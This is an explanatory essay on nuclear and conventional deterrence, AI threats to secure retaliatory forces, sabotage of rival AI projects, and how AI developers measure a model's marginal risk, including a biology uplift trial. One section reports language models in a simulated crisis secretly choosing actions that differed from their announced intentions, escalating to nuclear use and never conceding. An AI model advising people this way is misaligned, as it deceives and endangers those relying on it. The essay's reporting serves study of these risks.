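Private statements can also be arguments for a policy. Kennedy called the Jupiters useless while trying to persuade his advisers to consider giving them up, and Norstad, who wanted to keep them, was defending his own command. Garthoff wrote two papers on 27 October. In one, he estimated how many American weapons would survive an attack and wrote that the Soviet bases in Cuba seriously diluted the American deterrent. In the other, he urged Washington to refuse Khrushchev's trade and hold out for a Soviet defeat, and described the same bases as an appreciable military gain "not seriously affecting the strategic military balance".

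## What statistics and surveys show about forces stationed abroad

To test whether stationing forces abroad usually protects the host, researchers have to study deployments that caused disputes, deployments that didn't, and countries that never hosted foreign forces. Their studies suggest that an alliance with a nuclear power does a great deal to prevent attacks and that heavy ground forces probably help. Stationing nuclear weapons or a small garrison on the ally's soil seems to add much less protection.

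### Nuclear weapons on an ally's soil

Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, asked whether a nuclear power has to put weapons in an ally's territory to deter attacks on that ally, or whether announcing the commitment is enough. They used declassified documents and other historical sources to list every publicly known case of a state stationing nuclear weapons abroad between 1945 and 2000, and found 23. The hosts included Morocco, the Philippines, Turkey and West Germany.

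*To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) reports a statistically negligible difference in how often countries were attacked between those that hosted foreign nuclear weapons and those that did not. Many countries in both groups were never attacked. Having a nuclear-armed ally, however, was one of the best protections against attack, and far better than having an ally without nuclear weapons.

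The result fits the view that only a penalty for backing down can change what a protector will do. A public treaty mainly works by creating such a penalty, while much of the cost of a weapons deployment has been spent whether or not the protector backs down. The result fits equally well with saturation, the idea that weapons deployed abroad add little because the protector could already destroy the attacker from home.

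Fuhrmann and Sechser conclude that the case for keeping American nuclear bombs in Europe is particularly weak. That goes further than their evidence, because they measured attacks on host countries, and a government may want the bombs for other reasons. They also combined 23 very different deployments, from missiles that could reach Moscow to bombs for aircraft in the Philippines. Some of these were secret at the time, and a government can't send a signal with a weapon it keeps secret, so including them could hide an effect of the visible deployments.

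### Why a useful deployment can look useless

States do not choose at random which countries host their forces. If they send forces where an attack is most likely, a simple comparison between host countries and others will make the forces look less useful than they are. Social scientists call this a selection effect.

In a hypothetical set of 100 countries, 60 have a dangerous neighbour and 40 do not. Without foreign troops, the yearly chance of being attacked is 8 per cent for a country in the first group and 2 per cent for one in the second. Stationing a protector's troops in a country halves its risk. The protector has enough troops for 40 countries and sends them all to countries in the first group.

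| | Countries | Risk of attack per year | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous neighbour, troops | 40 | 4% | 1.6 |
| Dangerous neighbour, no troops | 20 | 8% | 1.6 |
| Quiet, no troops | 40 | 2% | 0.8 |

The 40 hosts can expect 1.6 attacks a year in total and the 60 other countries 2.4, a rate of 4 per cent in both groups. An analyst comparing the two groups would conclude that the troops have no effect, although they prevent 1.6 attacks a year. If the dangerous neighbours attacked with a probability of 10 per cent instead of 8, the troops would seem to provoke attacks.

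Analysts can correct for this by comparing hosts only with countries in equal danger, which in this example gives the right answer of 4 per cent against 8. The level of danger facing real countries isn't known, so they estimate it from things like border disputes and past clashes. If a government sends troops because of a secret intelligence report, no dataset will include that reason.

Selection can also make a policy look better than it is. Nuclear powers may sign treaties mainly with countries they would defend anyway. If rivals know this, the treaty will appear to deter attacks that the nuclear power's existing interest in its ally already deterred. This may weaken Fuhrmann and Sechser's finding about alliances.

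Selection may be less of a problem for their finding about weapons. In a dissertation with its own dataset of American nuclear deployments, Sorg found that the choice of hosts fits the aims of assuring allies and projecting power, but not of deterring attacks on the hosts. If the weapons did not go mainly to the countries in most danger, selection is less likely to have hidden a large deterrent effect.

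### Tanks, light infantry and aircraft

American troops have served in so many countries that there is far more data on them than on nuclear weapons. In the RAND study *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, Frederick, Watts and colleagues (2020) studied which kinds of American force make conflict less likely. They took pairs of states that could realistically have fought each other and counted each pair twice for every year from 1950 to 2010, once with each state as the possible attacker, which gave 66,602 observations. In 2,003 of these, or 3 per cent, the possible attacker started a militarised dispute, which can be anything from a threat to a full war. Only 115 involved a war.

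The team tried to account for selection by leaving out forces that were already fighting and comparing each year's disputes with the forces present a year earlier, so that troops rushed in to meet a threat would not seem to have caused it. The main models, which use 42,559 of the observations, also control for alliances, territorial claims, the balance of military strength and American military aid.

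Finally, the team estimated how likely each country was to be among the top tenth of hosts and used these estimates, known as propensity scores, to adjust the comparison. An alliance with the United States multiplied the odds of being a large host by about 3.4, and each extra point on an index of outside threats multiplied them by 1.3. Danger did attract troops, as in the example above, but these estimates explain only part of where the troops went, so some selection effect probably remains.

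The clearest result is that violent disputes were less likely when heavy ground forces, such as tank, mechanised and artillery units, were stationed in countries near the one under threat. The team gave troops less weight the longer they would take to arrive. Violent disputes occurred in roughly 3 per cent of cases, and the equivalent of about 100,000 heavy troops nearby was associated with a risk about half as high. In the main model, each doubling of these troops lowers the odds of a violent dispute by about 16 per cent.

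In some of the models, the only measure of forces inside the threatened country is whether the United States had at least a battalion there, or more than one fighter squadron. The table converts these models' coefficients into changes in the odds of a dispute, compared with having no such force. Because disputes are rare, doubling the odds roughly doubles the risk.

| American force in the country | Odds of a threat or show of force | Odds of violence or war |
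|---|---|---|
| Heavy ground forces | 2.6 times as high | 0.26 times as high |
| Light ground forces | 2.1 times as high | 1.8 times as high (weak evidence) |
| Fighter aircraft | No clear change | No clear change |

Heavy forces seem to prevent serious violence, while light forces such as infantry and airborne units seem to attract hostility. Both results rest on very few countries. The result for light forces comes almost entirely from Japan, which has long hosted many of them and has been a frequent target of North Korea, the Soviet Union and later Russia. In most of the models, the benefit of heavy forces inside a country depends on including West Germany during the Cold War, but in the model used for the table it remains even when West Germany is excluded. Countries with heavy forces also faced more threats, but this increase comes mostly from disputes involving Serbia and Kosovo, and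 the researchers think it should be discounted.

The result for heavy forces in nearby countries has broader support, but it disappears when the models include only potential aggressors that were likely adversaries of the United States, the states that American forces are there to deter. This restriction leaves 3,229 observations and a margin of error wide enough to include both a useful deterrent effect and a harmful effect.

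Frederick and colleagues found little evidence that mobile forces deter. Different models gave contradictory results for aircraft. Aircraft carriers seemed to make war between other states more likely, but the team regards this link as a coincidence. It came from four war-years, in the wars between India and China, Honduras and El Salvador, and Iran and Iraq, in which carriers happened to have been fairly near. Mobile forces may still deter, since a carrier's location last year is a poor measure of where it could be next week.

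The US Army sponsored the study, which found that the Army's heaviest units deter best. The results for light forces were less favorable, and the report includes the coefficients that weaken its main finding.

The same study examined about two dozen crises in which the United States sent extra forces to help a threatened state. Slightly more than a quarter of these escalated to major clashes or war, compared with about two-thirds of all crises. However, the United States may have sent forces mainly when it expected the other side to back down, and there were too few cases to correct for this selection. The states it helped were also no more likely than others to get what they wanted, which counts against the idea that moving forces forward wins concessions.

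In one of these crises, in October 1994, the United States rushed forces to the Gulf after Iraqi troops moved towards Kuwait. Saddam Hussein backed down and formally recognised Kuwait's independence and borders. Iraqi records suggest that he thought he could survive air strikes but feared ground troops, because only they could remove him from power. He had lost a war to the same army three years earlier, so much of the deployment's effect on him may have come from that experience.

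### Soldiers as tripwires

A tripwire force is too small to stop an invasion. If it deters an invader, it does so because the invader would have to kill some of its soldiers, and their deaths would bring their country into the war. The standard example, from Schelling, is the garrison in Berlin. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, a 2018 University of Chicago dissertation, extends the idea to wars without nuclear weapons. It argues that nationalism makes people everywhere want to retaliate for the killing of their own soldiers, so even a cheap deployment makes it hard for their government to stay out of the war.

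*The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) disputes the argument that a small force abroad deters attack because the deaths of its soldiers would provoke a wider intervention. A small force cannot prevent an attacker from taking what it wants and digging in, after which the protector would have to fight a much harder war to reverse the loss. The deaths may also fail to provoke a wider intervention. Reiter and Poast conclude that troops deter only if there are enough of them to shift the local balance of power. They warn that a false belief in tripwires could encourage Washington to save money by cutting its force in South Korea.

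Their evidence comes from three twentieth-century attempts at deterrence, so they can follow each decision closely but cannot estimate an average effect. One of them, the American attempt to deter North Korea in 1949, succeeded. The last American combat units left South Korea that June, and the North invaded a year later. This suggests that the troops had mattered but does not show why, because the soldiers who left could have fought an invasion themselves, and their deaths might also have brought in the rest of the army. Other things had changed too, including the position of Stalin, who had earlier refused to support an invasion but approved one in 1950.

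Survey experiments can test the claim about public anger directly. *The tripwire effect* (Musgrave and Ward, 2023) uses two kinds. In a vignette experiment, people read a short story about a crisis, and the researchers change a detail such as whether American soldiers have died. In a conjoint experiment, the researchers vary several details at once to see which ones matter most. They assign the versions at random, so selection is not a problem. The people who read about the deaths are, on average, no more warlike to begin with than the others.

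*Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), apparently an early version of the same research, reports that attacks on American troops abroad raised support for escalation "only modestly". The increase seemed to come more from a wish for revenge than from concern for the country's reputation. This matters for allies because air strikes on the attacker may satisfy a wish for revenge without winning back any lost territory.

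In the commitment model, a modest rise in public anger counts as a small penalty for staying out of a war. A penalty of 1 would not bring the protector in the earlier example into the war, but it would be enough to bring in a government that was already nearly willing to fight. A government that fears being dragged into a war can also bring its soldiers home before one starts.

The main weakness of these experiments is that respondents react to a few sentences about hypothetical deaths, without the weeks of news coverage and pictures of coffins that would follow real ones. The public also does not decide how to respond to an attack, and a tripwire can deter an attacker who believes it would trigger a response, even if that belief is wrong.

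### Which theories the results favour

The troop studies suggest that forces stationed abroad deter attacks more through their ability to fight than by acting as tripwires. Light infantry can die as easily as tank crews, so if the prospect of troop deaths were what deterred attackers, light forces should protect a host about as well as heavy ones, but in the RAND data they do not. However, heavy units are also expensive and slow to move, so sending them shows a firmer commitment, and the statistics cannot separate the effect of that commitment from the effect of the units' ability to win a battle.

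The evidence for commitment theory is strongest where the commitment is a public promise. Fuhrmann and Sechser's results support the idea that treaties deter attacks, but not the idea that weapons on the ally's soil make those treaties more convincing. None of the studies tests damage limitation, because they count attacks on hosts rather than the weapons that would survive a first strike. They also provide little evidence about risk-taking between nuclear powers. Extra disputes around light forces could occur because these forces create dangerous friction, or because Japan's neighbours are prone to disputes anyway.

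The results for tanks cannot make up for the shortage of nuclear cases. Suppose that each of the 23 hosts kept its weapons for 20 years, and that a similar country without them would suffer one attack in a century. Over 460 years of hosting, useless weapons would lead to an average of 4.6 attacks and weapons that halved the risk to 2.3. But chance alone would produce two attacks or fewer about one time in six if the weapons were useless, and three or more about 40 per cent of the time if they worked. (The durations and risks are invented.)

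Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it counts every year in every country as a separate test. West Germany, Italy, Turkey, Belgium and the Netherlands all belonged to NATO, and a Soviet attack on one would probably have meant war with them all, so their decades of peace are closer to one observation than to five. Cuba, the case that frightened leaders most, adds almost nothing to the count because the Soviet warheads were there for only two months.

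## Whether AI could weaken a secure retaliatory force

According to the saturation argument, extra weapons add almost nothing once a state is sure that it can retaliate. States try to protect their ability to retaliate by hiding missiles in submarines and on trucks, and by building command networks that can survive an attack. If AI let one side find the other's missiles, shoot them down or block the order to fire, the balance of forces would matter again, and so would weapons placed close to a rival.

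After a series of workshops at RAND, Geist and Lohn (2018) warned in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that AI could weaken a secure retaliatory force. They thought AI could undermine nuclear stability by 2040 even if the technology improved only modestly. They examined how AI might be used to find and target an enemy's weapons and to advise leaders on whether to escalate. A news summary, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), reported that they considered AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and worried more that AI would encourage people to take enormous risks.

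AI has since improved a great deal. But Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that its use in nuclear forces is still too new for anyone to measure the effect. The debate is therefore mostly about physics, costs and how defenders would respond.

### Finding submarines

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies look for submarines mainly by listening. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater, according to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025). Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI might help find them. They said it could combine faint signals from sonar, from instruments that sense how a steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and from satellite radar that looks for wakes on the surface.

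False alarms would make it hard to find missile submarines, even with AI. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. As an invented example, suppose that ten of them are somewhere in 40 million square kilometres, which the attacker divides into 400,000 squares. A very good algorithm recognises a submarine 99 per cent of the time and wrongly reports one in only 0.1 per cent of empty squares. Each search would still produce about 400 false contacts along with the ten real ones. Searching again would eliminate many of the false contacts, but the submarines keep moving, and the defender can create more false contacts by playing recordings of a submarine underwater.

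*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that detection improved only when AI was used to process data from passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse, and that the improvement was gradual. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Stefanick reports that passive sonar's range seems to be shrinking as submarines get quieter, so AI may only slow the decline.

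Cote (2019) emphasises that how well a submarine can hide depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where. American submarines have direct access to the open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, and their ports are near American allies, so they mostly stay close to home, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can protect them. Stefanick argues that new sensors will help protect these submarines before they help anyone hunt them, because a navy can install and maintain sensors much more easily near its own coast than near an enemy's. The US Navy also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with, down from 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

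Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), however, warned in *Transparent Oceans?* that submarines might eventually be unable to evade new methods of detection. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) suggests using a dense network of radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes, and laser satellites that could detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal positions only briefly and that underwater drones would then have to follow the submarines.

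Pimpale and Sanchez disagree about physics as well as the pace of AI. Pimpale expects AI to make the satellites cheap, but if Sanchez is right that they would not improve detection, even a thousand of them would not help much.

### Tracking mobile launchers

Missiles on trucks are a more promising target. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest, and AI is good at finding patterns in this kind of data. The attacker does not need an exact position, because it can cover the area where the launcher might be with nuclear warheads. If the launcher can drive in any direction at speed v, and a time t passes between the last sighting and the warhead's arrival, that area is

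A = π(vt)²

A launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in about 2,800 square kilometres after 30 minutes, but in only about 310 after ten. If one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, the attacker needs at least 100 warheads after 30 minutes and about 11 after ten.

Better tracking would make a missile based near the launchers much more valuable. If the last sighting is three hours old, cutting the missile's flight from 30 minutes to ten removes only 18 per cent of the area the launcher could have reached. If AI tracks the launcher until the missile is fired, the same cut removes 89 per cent.

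The defender has cheap countermeasures. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, decoy trucks, tunnels and short moves at night or under cloud. Radar works in darkness and through cloud, but it can't reliably tell a well-made decoy from a real launcher. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area the attacker has to search. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites, although this would be very provocative. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a planned American radar system could follow China's DF-31 launchers persistently, but thought they might not survive anyway because the American arsenal was so large.

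Suppose a country has 40 mobile launchers and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability p. The survival formula used for bombers and silos gives an average of 40(1 − p) surviving launchers. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance that none survives is p^40.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
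| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |

An improvement from 90 to 95 per cent halves the number of survivors, but the attacker would still face retaliation seven times out of eight.

Treating each launcher's survival as independent is a poor assumption, because one algorithm would be tracking them all. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the algorithm works and the attacker destroys all 40 launchers, and a 5 per cent chance that the defender has learned to fool it and all 40 survive. Two launchers still survive on average, as in the second row of the table, but the chance of destroying every launcher rises from 13 to 95 per cent, and a failed attack leaves 40 launchers instead of two or three. Shared errors therefore make both complete success and complete failure more likely. The attacker cannot tell from past performance which to expect, because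 a sensible defender would save its best deception for a war.

### Improving missile defence

An attacker with a missile defence does not have to destroy every launcher, because it can try to intercept whatever the survivors fire. Suppose each of the 40 launchers has one missile and a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed. The chance that no missile gets through is 1.5 per cent without a defence and 45 per cent with one that has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each missile fired. This is why Kent and Thaler thought nationwide defences most helped the side that struck first.

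But 80 per cent is optimistic. An interceptor has to hit a warhead moving through space at about 20 times the speed of sound, within the half-hour or less that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Decoys that look like warheads are cheaper than interceptors. If decoys halve the defence's success rate to 40 per cent, the chance that nothing gets through falls to 8 per cent. AI could help to tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn the difference from the rival's missile tests, and Winter-Levy notes that the rival could deliberately make those tests misleading. A state could also avoid the missile defence by using nuclear torpedoes or smuggled bombs.

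Pimpale argues that these limits are economic. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defence loses a spending race. AI could reverse this by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork, and Pimpale expects it to cut the price of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. But in Pimpale's example, the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile, before counting decoys.

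Even a tenfold cost cut looks ambitious. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 31 to 51 per cent of their money on making and launching their products and the rest on research and administration. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require removing 68 to 80 per cent of production costs. Pimpale points out that production includes office work and that component prices include suppliers' research, so a large saving is plausible, but cheaper engineering alone would not be enough.

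### Intruding into command systems

Surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their crews to fire. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and command posts. AI is already useful for finding flaws in software, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence. But Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to gain outright control of a rival's warning system and could more realistically confuse or delay it. A short delay could still help an attacker who needed the time to destroy launchers.

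AI cannot make a nuclear bomb reach a bunker 700 metres underground, and states keep several separate ways of sending an order. A cyberattacker would also have to stay inside the network undetected for a long time, and could not test the malware on the real target because the test might look like the start of a war. Some states have prepared for a total loss of communications. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country.

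The defender's countermeasures may be more dangerous than the intrusion. A government that fears for its communications can let lower-ranking officers fire on their own authority, which creates the same problem Moscow had with Pliyev's tactical weapons in Cuba. It can also put AI in its warning system to gain time. Developers would have to train such a system on simulated nuclear attacks because there is no record of real ones. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust the machine too much to make that judgment.

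Horowitz expects governments to take such risks mainly when they doubt that their forces would survive an attack. If so, AI would endanger peace most where retaliation was already uncertain, and a government's belief that AI threatened its missiles could do harm even if it was false.

### How sure an attacker would have to be

To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 40 launchers, an attacker needs a 99.87 per cent chance of destroying each one, assuming the attacks are independent. A leader willing to accept only a 1 per cent risk of retaliation would need 99.97 per cent. Being reasonably confident of even the lower figure would take more than 2,300 successful tests in a row. An air force could run tests against its own trucks, but these would not reproduce the enemy's deceptions. The attacker would also have to deal with missile submarines, one of which can carry as many as 200 warheads.

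Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that secure retaliation will probably survive AI. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system that listed the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with supposedly complete certainty, and would fire hundreds of missiles on that basis. But both worry that states, to protect their forces, would build more warheads and decoys, drive launchers faster and communicate less, which would cost money and make accidents more likely.

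Supporters of damage limitation would object to requiring near-certainty, because they would see a large gain in destroying even 95 per cent of a rival's weapons. Better tracking would not settle this old disagreement between Jervis and Kroenig.

Speed is a more serious problem for the optimists, because almost every countermeasure works only if the defender has time to adopt it. The US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War because Moscow was slow to make them quieter. A rival would see new satellites and interceptors years before they were ready, but might see no sign of an AI system that got much more out of existing data. Winter-Levy accepts that very rapid progress in AI could leave a defender dangerously exposed for a time, though he expects armed forces to be slow to trust a new system with the decision to attack.

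AI can also help states hide their forces. Fetter and Sankaran note in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024) that the technologies that could expose mobile forces could also improve deception, communication and warning. Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND paper, goes further, arguing that AI may be a "fog of war machine", as quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

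The case that a force could still retaliate is therefore strong for American submarines and weaker for a small force of launchers facing a rival with a large and sudden lead in AI. Pimpale's forecast depends on several expensive projects all succeeding, but a defender cannot safely wait to see whether they do.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state would disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, before the project succeeded. The state would fear for its survival whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. Its options would range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to bombing data centres. If every government expects this response, none has much reason to make a bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM),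 after mutual assured destruction.

One weakness of the comparison is that nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage would have to come before the danger appeared, based on an estimate of what a rival's next model could do. A government might act too early and start a war over a harmless project, or act too late and achieve nothing. Pimpale also lists sabotage among the defender's options, but says it works only before the lead has become large.

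*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes two other objections. First, AI improves partly through better algorithms and hardware, and it is hard to see how attacks on particular projects would stop those advances. Second, if developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make the situation very unstable.

Whether sabotage is justified also depends on how dangerous the rival's AI is. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Unless it breaks nuclear deterrence, the first country to build it will not be able to dominate the others, and a breakdown of deterrence would endanger every country, including the first. A government therefore has much less reason to bomb a rival's data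 centre if it trusts its submarines to survive an attack and retaliate.

### AI models in simulated crises

Geist and Lohn's other concern was AI as an adviser. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a two-move war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion between players or simply state the team's actions. The models, all now long out of date, also failed to reflect the players' different backgrounds and preferences.

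In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. (Kenneth Payne is not Keith Payne, the critic of small nuclear forces.) The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

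| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, which an accident escalated to all-out war. One was a wider campaign of nuclear strikes and the other was only a final nuclear warning. When one model threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other reduced its violence only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options for concession, even when it was losing.

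GPT-5.2 played much more ruthlessly in games with a deadline than in those without one, where it was cautious. It won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins were in games with a deadline. If the wins had fallen at random, that would have happened about 3 per cent of the time. The difference is probably real, but the crisis stories varied along with the deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate their effects.

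The rules help explain why the models refused to make concessions. Each turn, the side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded anything would normally lose ground. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the rules included no penalty for civilian deaths. This made the disaster D far too small in the formula for holding out in a crisis. A player that understood the scoring had good reason to escalate, so the models' choices could reflect either recklessness or skilled play.

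These results are weak evidence about how real leaders would behave. Kennedy and Khrushchev feared for their own countries rather than playing for territory in a scored game, and both made concessions. The games are better evidence that a model's advice can change sharply with how someone describes a crisis, although newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that using nuclear weapons will remain a human political decision, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should control it. If people do keep that decision, the relevant experiment would give officials the same crisis with and without an AI adviser and compare their decisions.

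## How AI developers measure the risk a model adds

AI developers also compare outcomes with and without a model when they estimate its marginal risk. They ask how much easier the model makes it to cause a particular harm, such as an epidemic or a major cyberattack, and then decide which safeguards it needs. Their estimate can depend as much on what they compare the model with as on the model.

Developers can estimate a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds, or absolute risk, which is the total chance of a catastrophe. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), consider marginal risk easier to measure because catastrophes are rare and leave little evidence for estimating their probability. They think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, but they object to a company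 measuring it by comparing its model with competitors' models.

### From a named harm to a decision

A developer starts by naming the harm and the people who might cause it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, separates known biological and chemical weapons from new ones. For known weapons, the company considers whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it considers whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. A model that explains standard laboratory methods might greatly help someone with a science degree but barely help the well-funded team.

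The developer then chooses a baseline. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world in which the best available AI models are those of 2023. Other possible baselines are a world without AI, the developer's own previous model, or a rival's current model.

Next, it measures how well people do with the model and without it. In full, the calculation is

marginal risk = (attempts with the model × chance of success) − (attempts without it × chance of success)

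Experiments usually measure only the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack and 5 per cent succeed. If a new model raises the success rate to 6 per cent and leads another 50 people to try, the number of successful attacks rises from five to nine. An experiment that recruits its own participants would detect the higher success rate, which accounts for one of the four extra attacks, but would miss the 50 additional attempts, which account for the other three.

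To decide whether the added risk is acceptable, OpenAI has an internal safety group review reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, assess the remaining risk and advise the company's leaders. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the company's safeguard standard for models with "High" capability "super vague" because it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

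The choice of baseline can reverse the decision. In the hypothetical example below, 12 of 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a new model's help.

| Baseline | Novices who succeed without the new model | Added by the new model | Success rate compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks only | 2 | 10 | 6 times as high |
| Internet search | 5 | 7 | 2.4 times |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 6 | 6 | 2 times |
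| The developer's previous model | 10 | 2 | 1.2 times |
| A rival's current model | 11 | 1 | 1.1 times |

If the developer must strengthen its safeguards whenever a model at least doubles the success rate, it has to act in the first three rows but not the last two. All five comparisons are correct. The last one estimates the effect of withholding this model while the rival's stays on the market. The third estimates how much danger AI has added since 2023, which is closer to what a government would want to know.

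### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

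An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models, but nobody taught them the biology or told them which materials to choose. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could repeat the tasks as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

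The researchers had decided in advance to focus on three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but because so few people succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

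The trial was too small for a task this hard. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting 40.4 per cent of the AI group and 18.8 per cent of the internet group to succeed. The trial did not find a large effect, but at the internet group's actual success rate, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

There were some signs in the individual tasks that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. They also succeeded about six days sooner. No difference in success on a single task was statistically significant across all 153 people, but the one for growing cells was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate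 on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all.

Under the rule in the invented example, a developer cannot tell from this estimate whether to strengthen its safeguards, because the interval includes both no effect and a doubling. The decision depends on whether the company requires proof of danger before strengthening its safeguards or proof of safety before leaving them alone.

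### Why the result does not settle the matter for newer models

The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed models from the GPT-6.1 series.

Better models could fix some of the failures. The models gave the AI group useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A model that makes fewer of these mistakes could get more people past that stage. It might help less with manual skills and with judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because these skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

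Users may also have changed since the trial. In the trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and people with another year's practice might be better at asking for help. But those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so practice may not matter much.

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst risk from the most advanced models. Their study also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would stop many amateurs before AI could make a difference.

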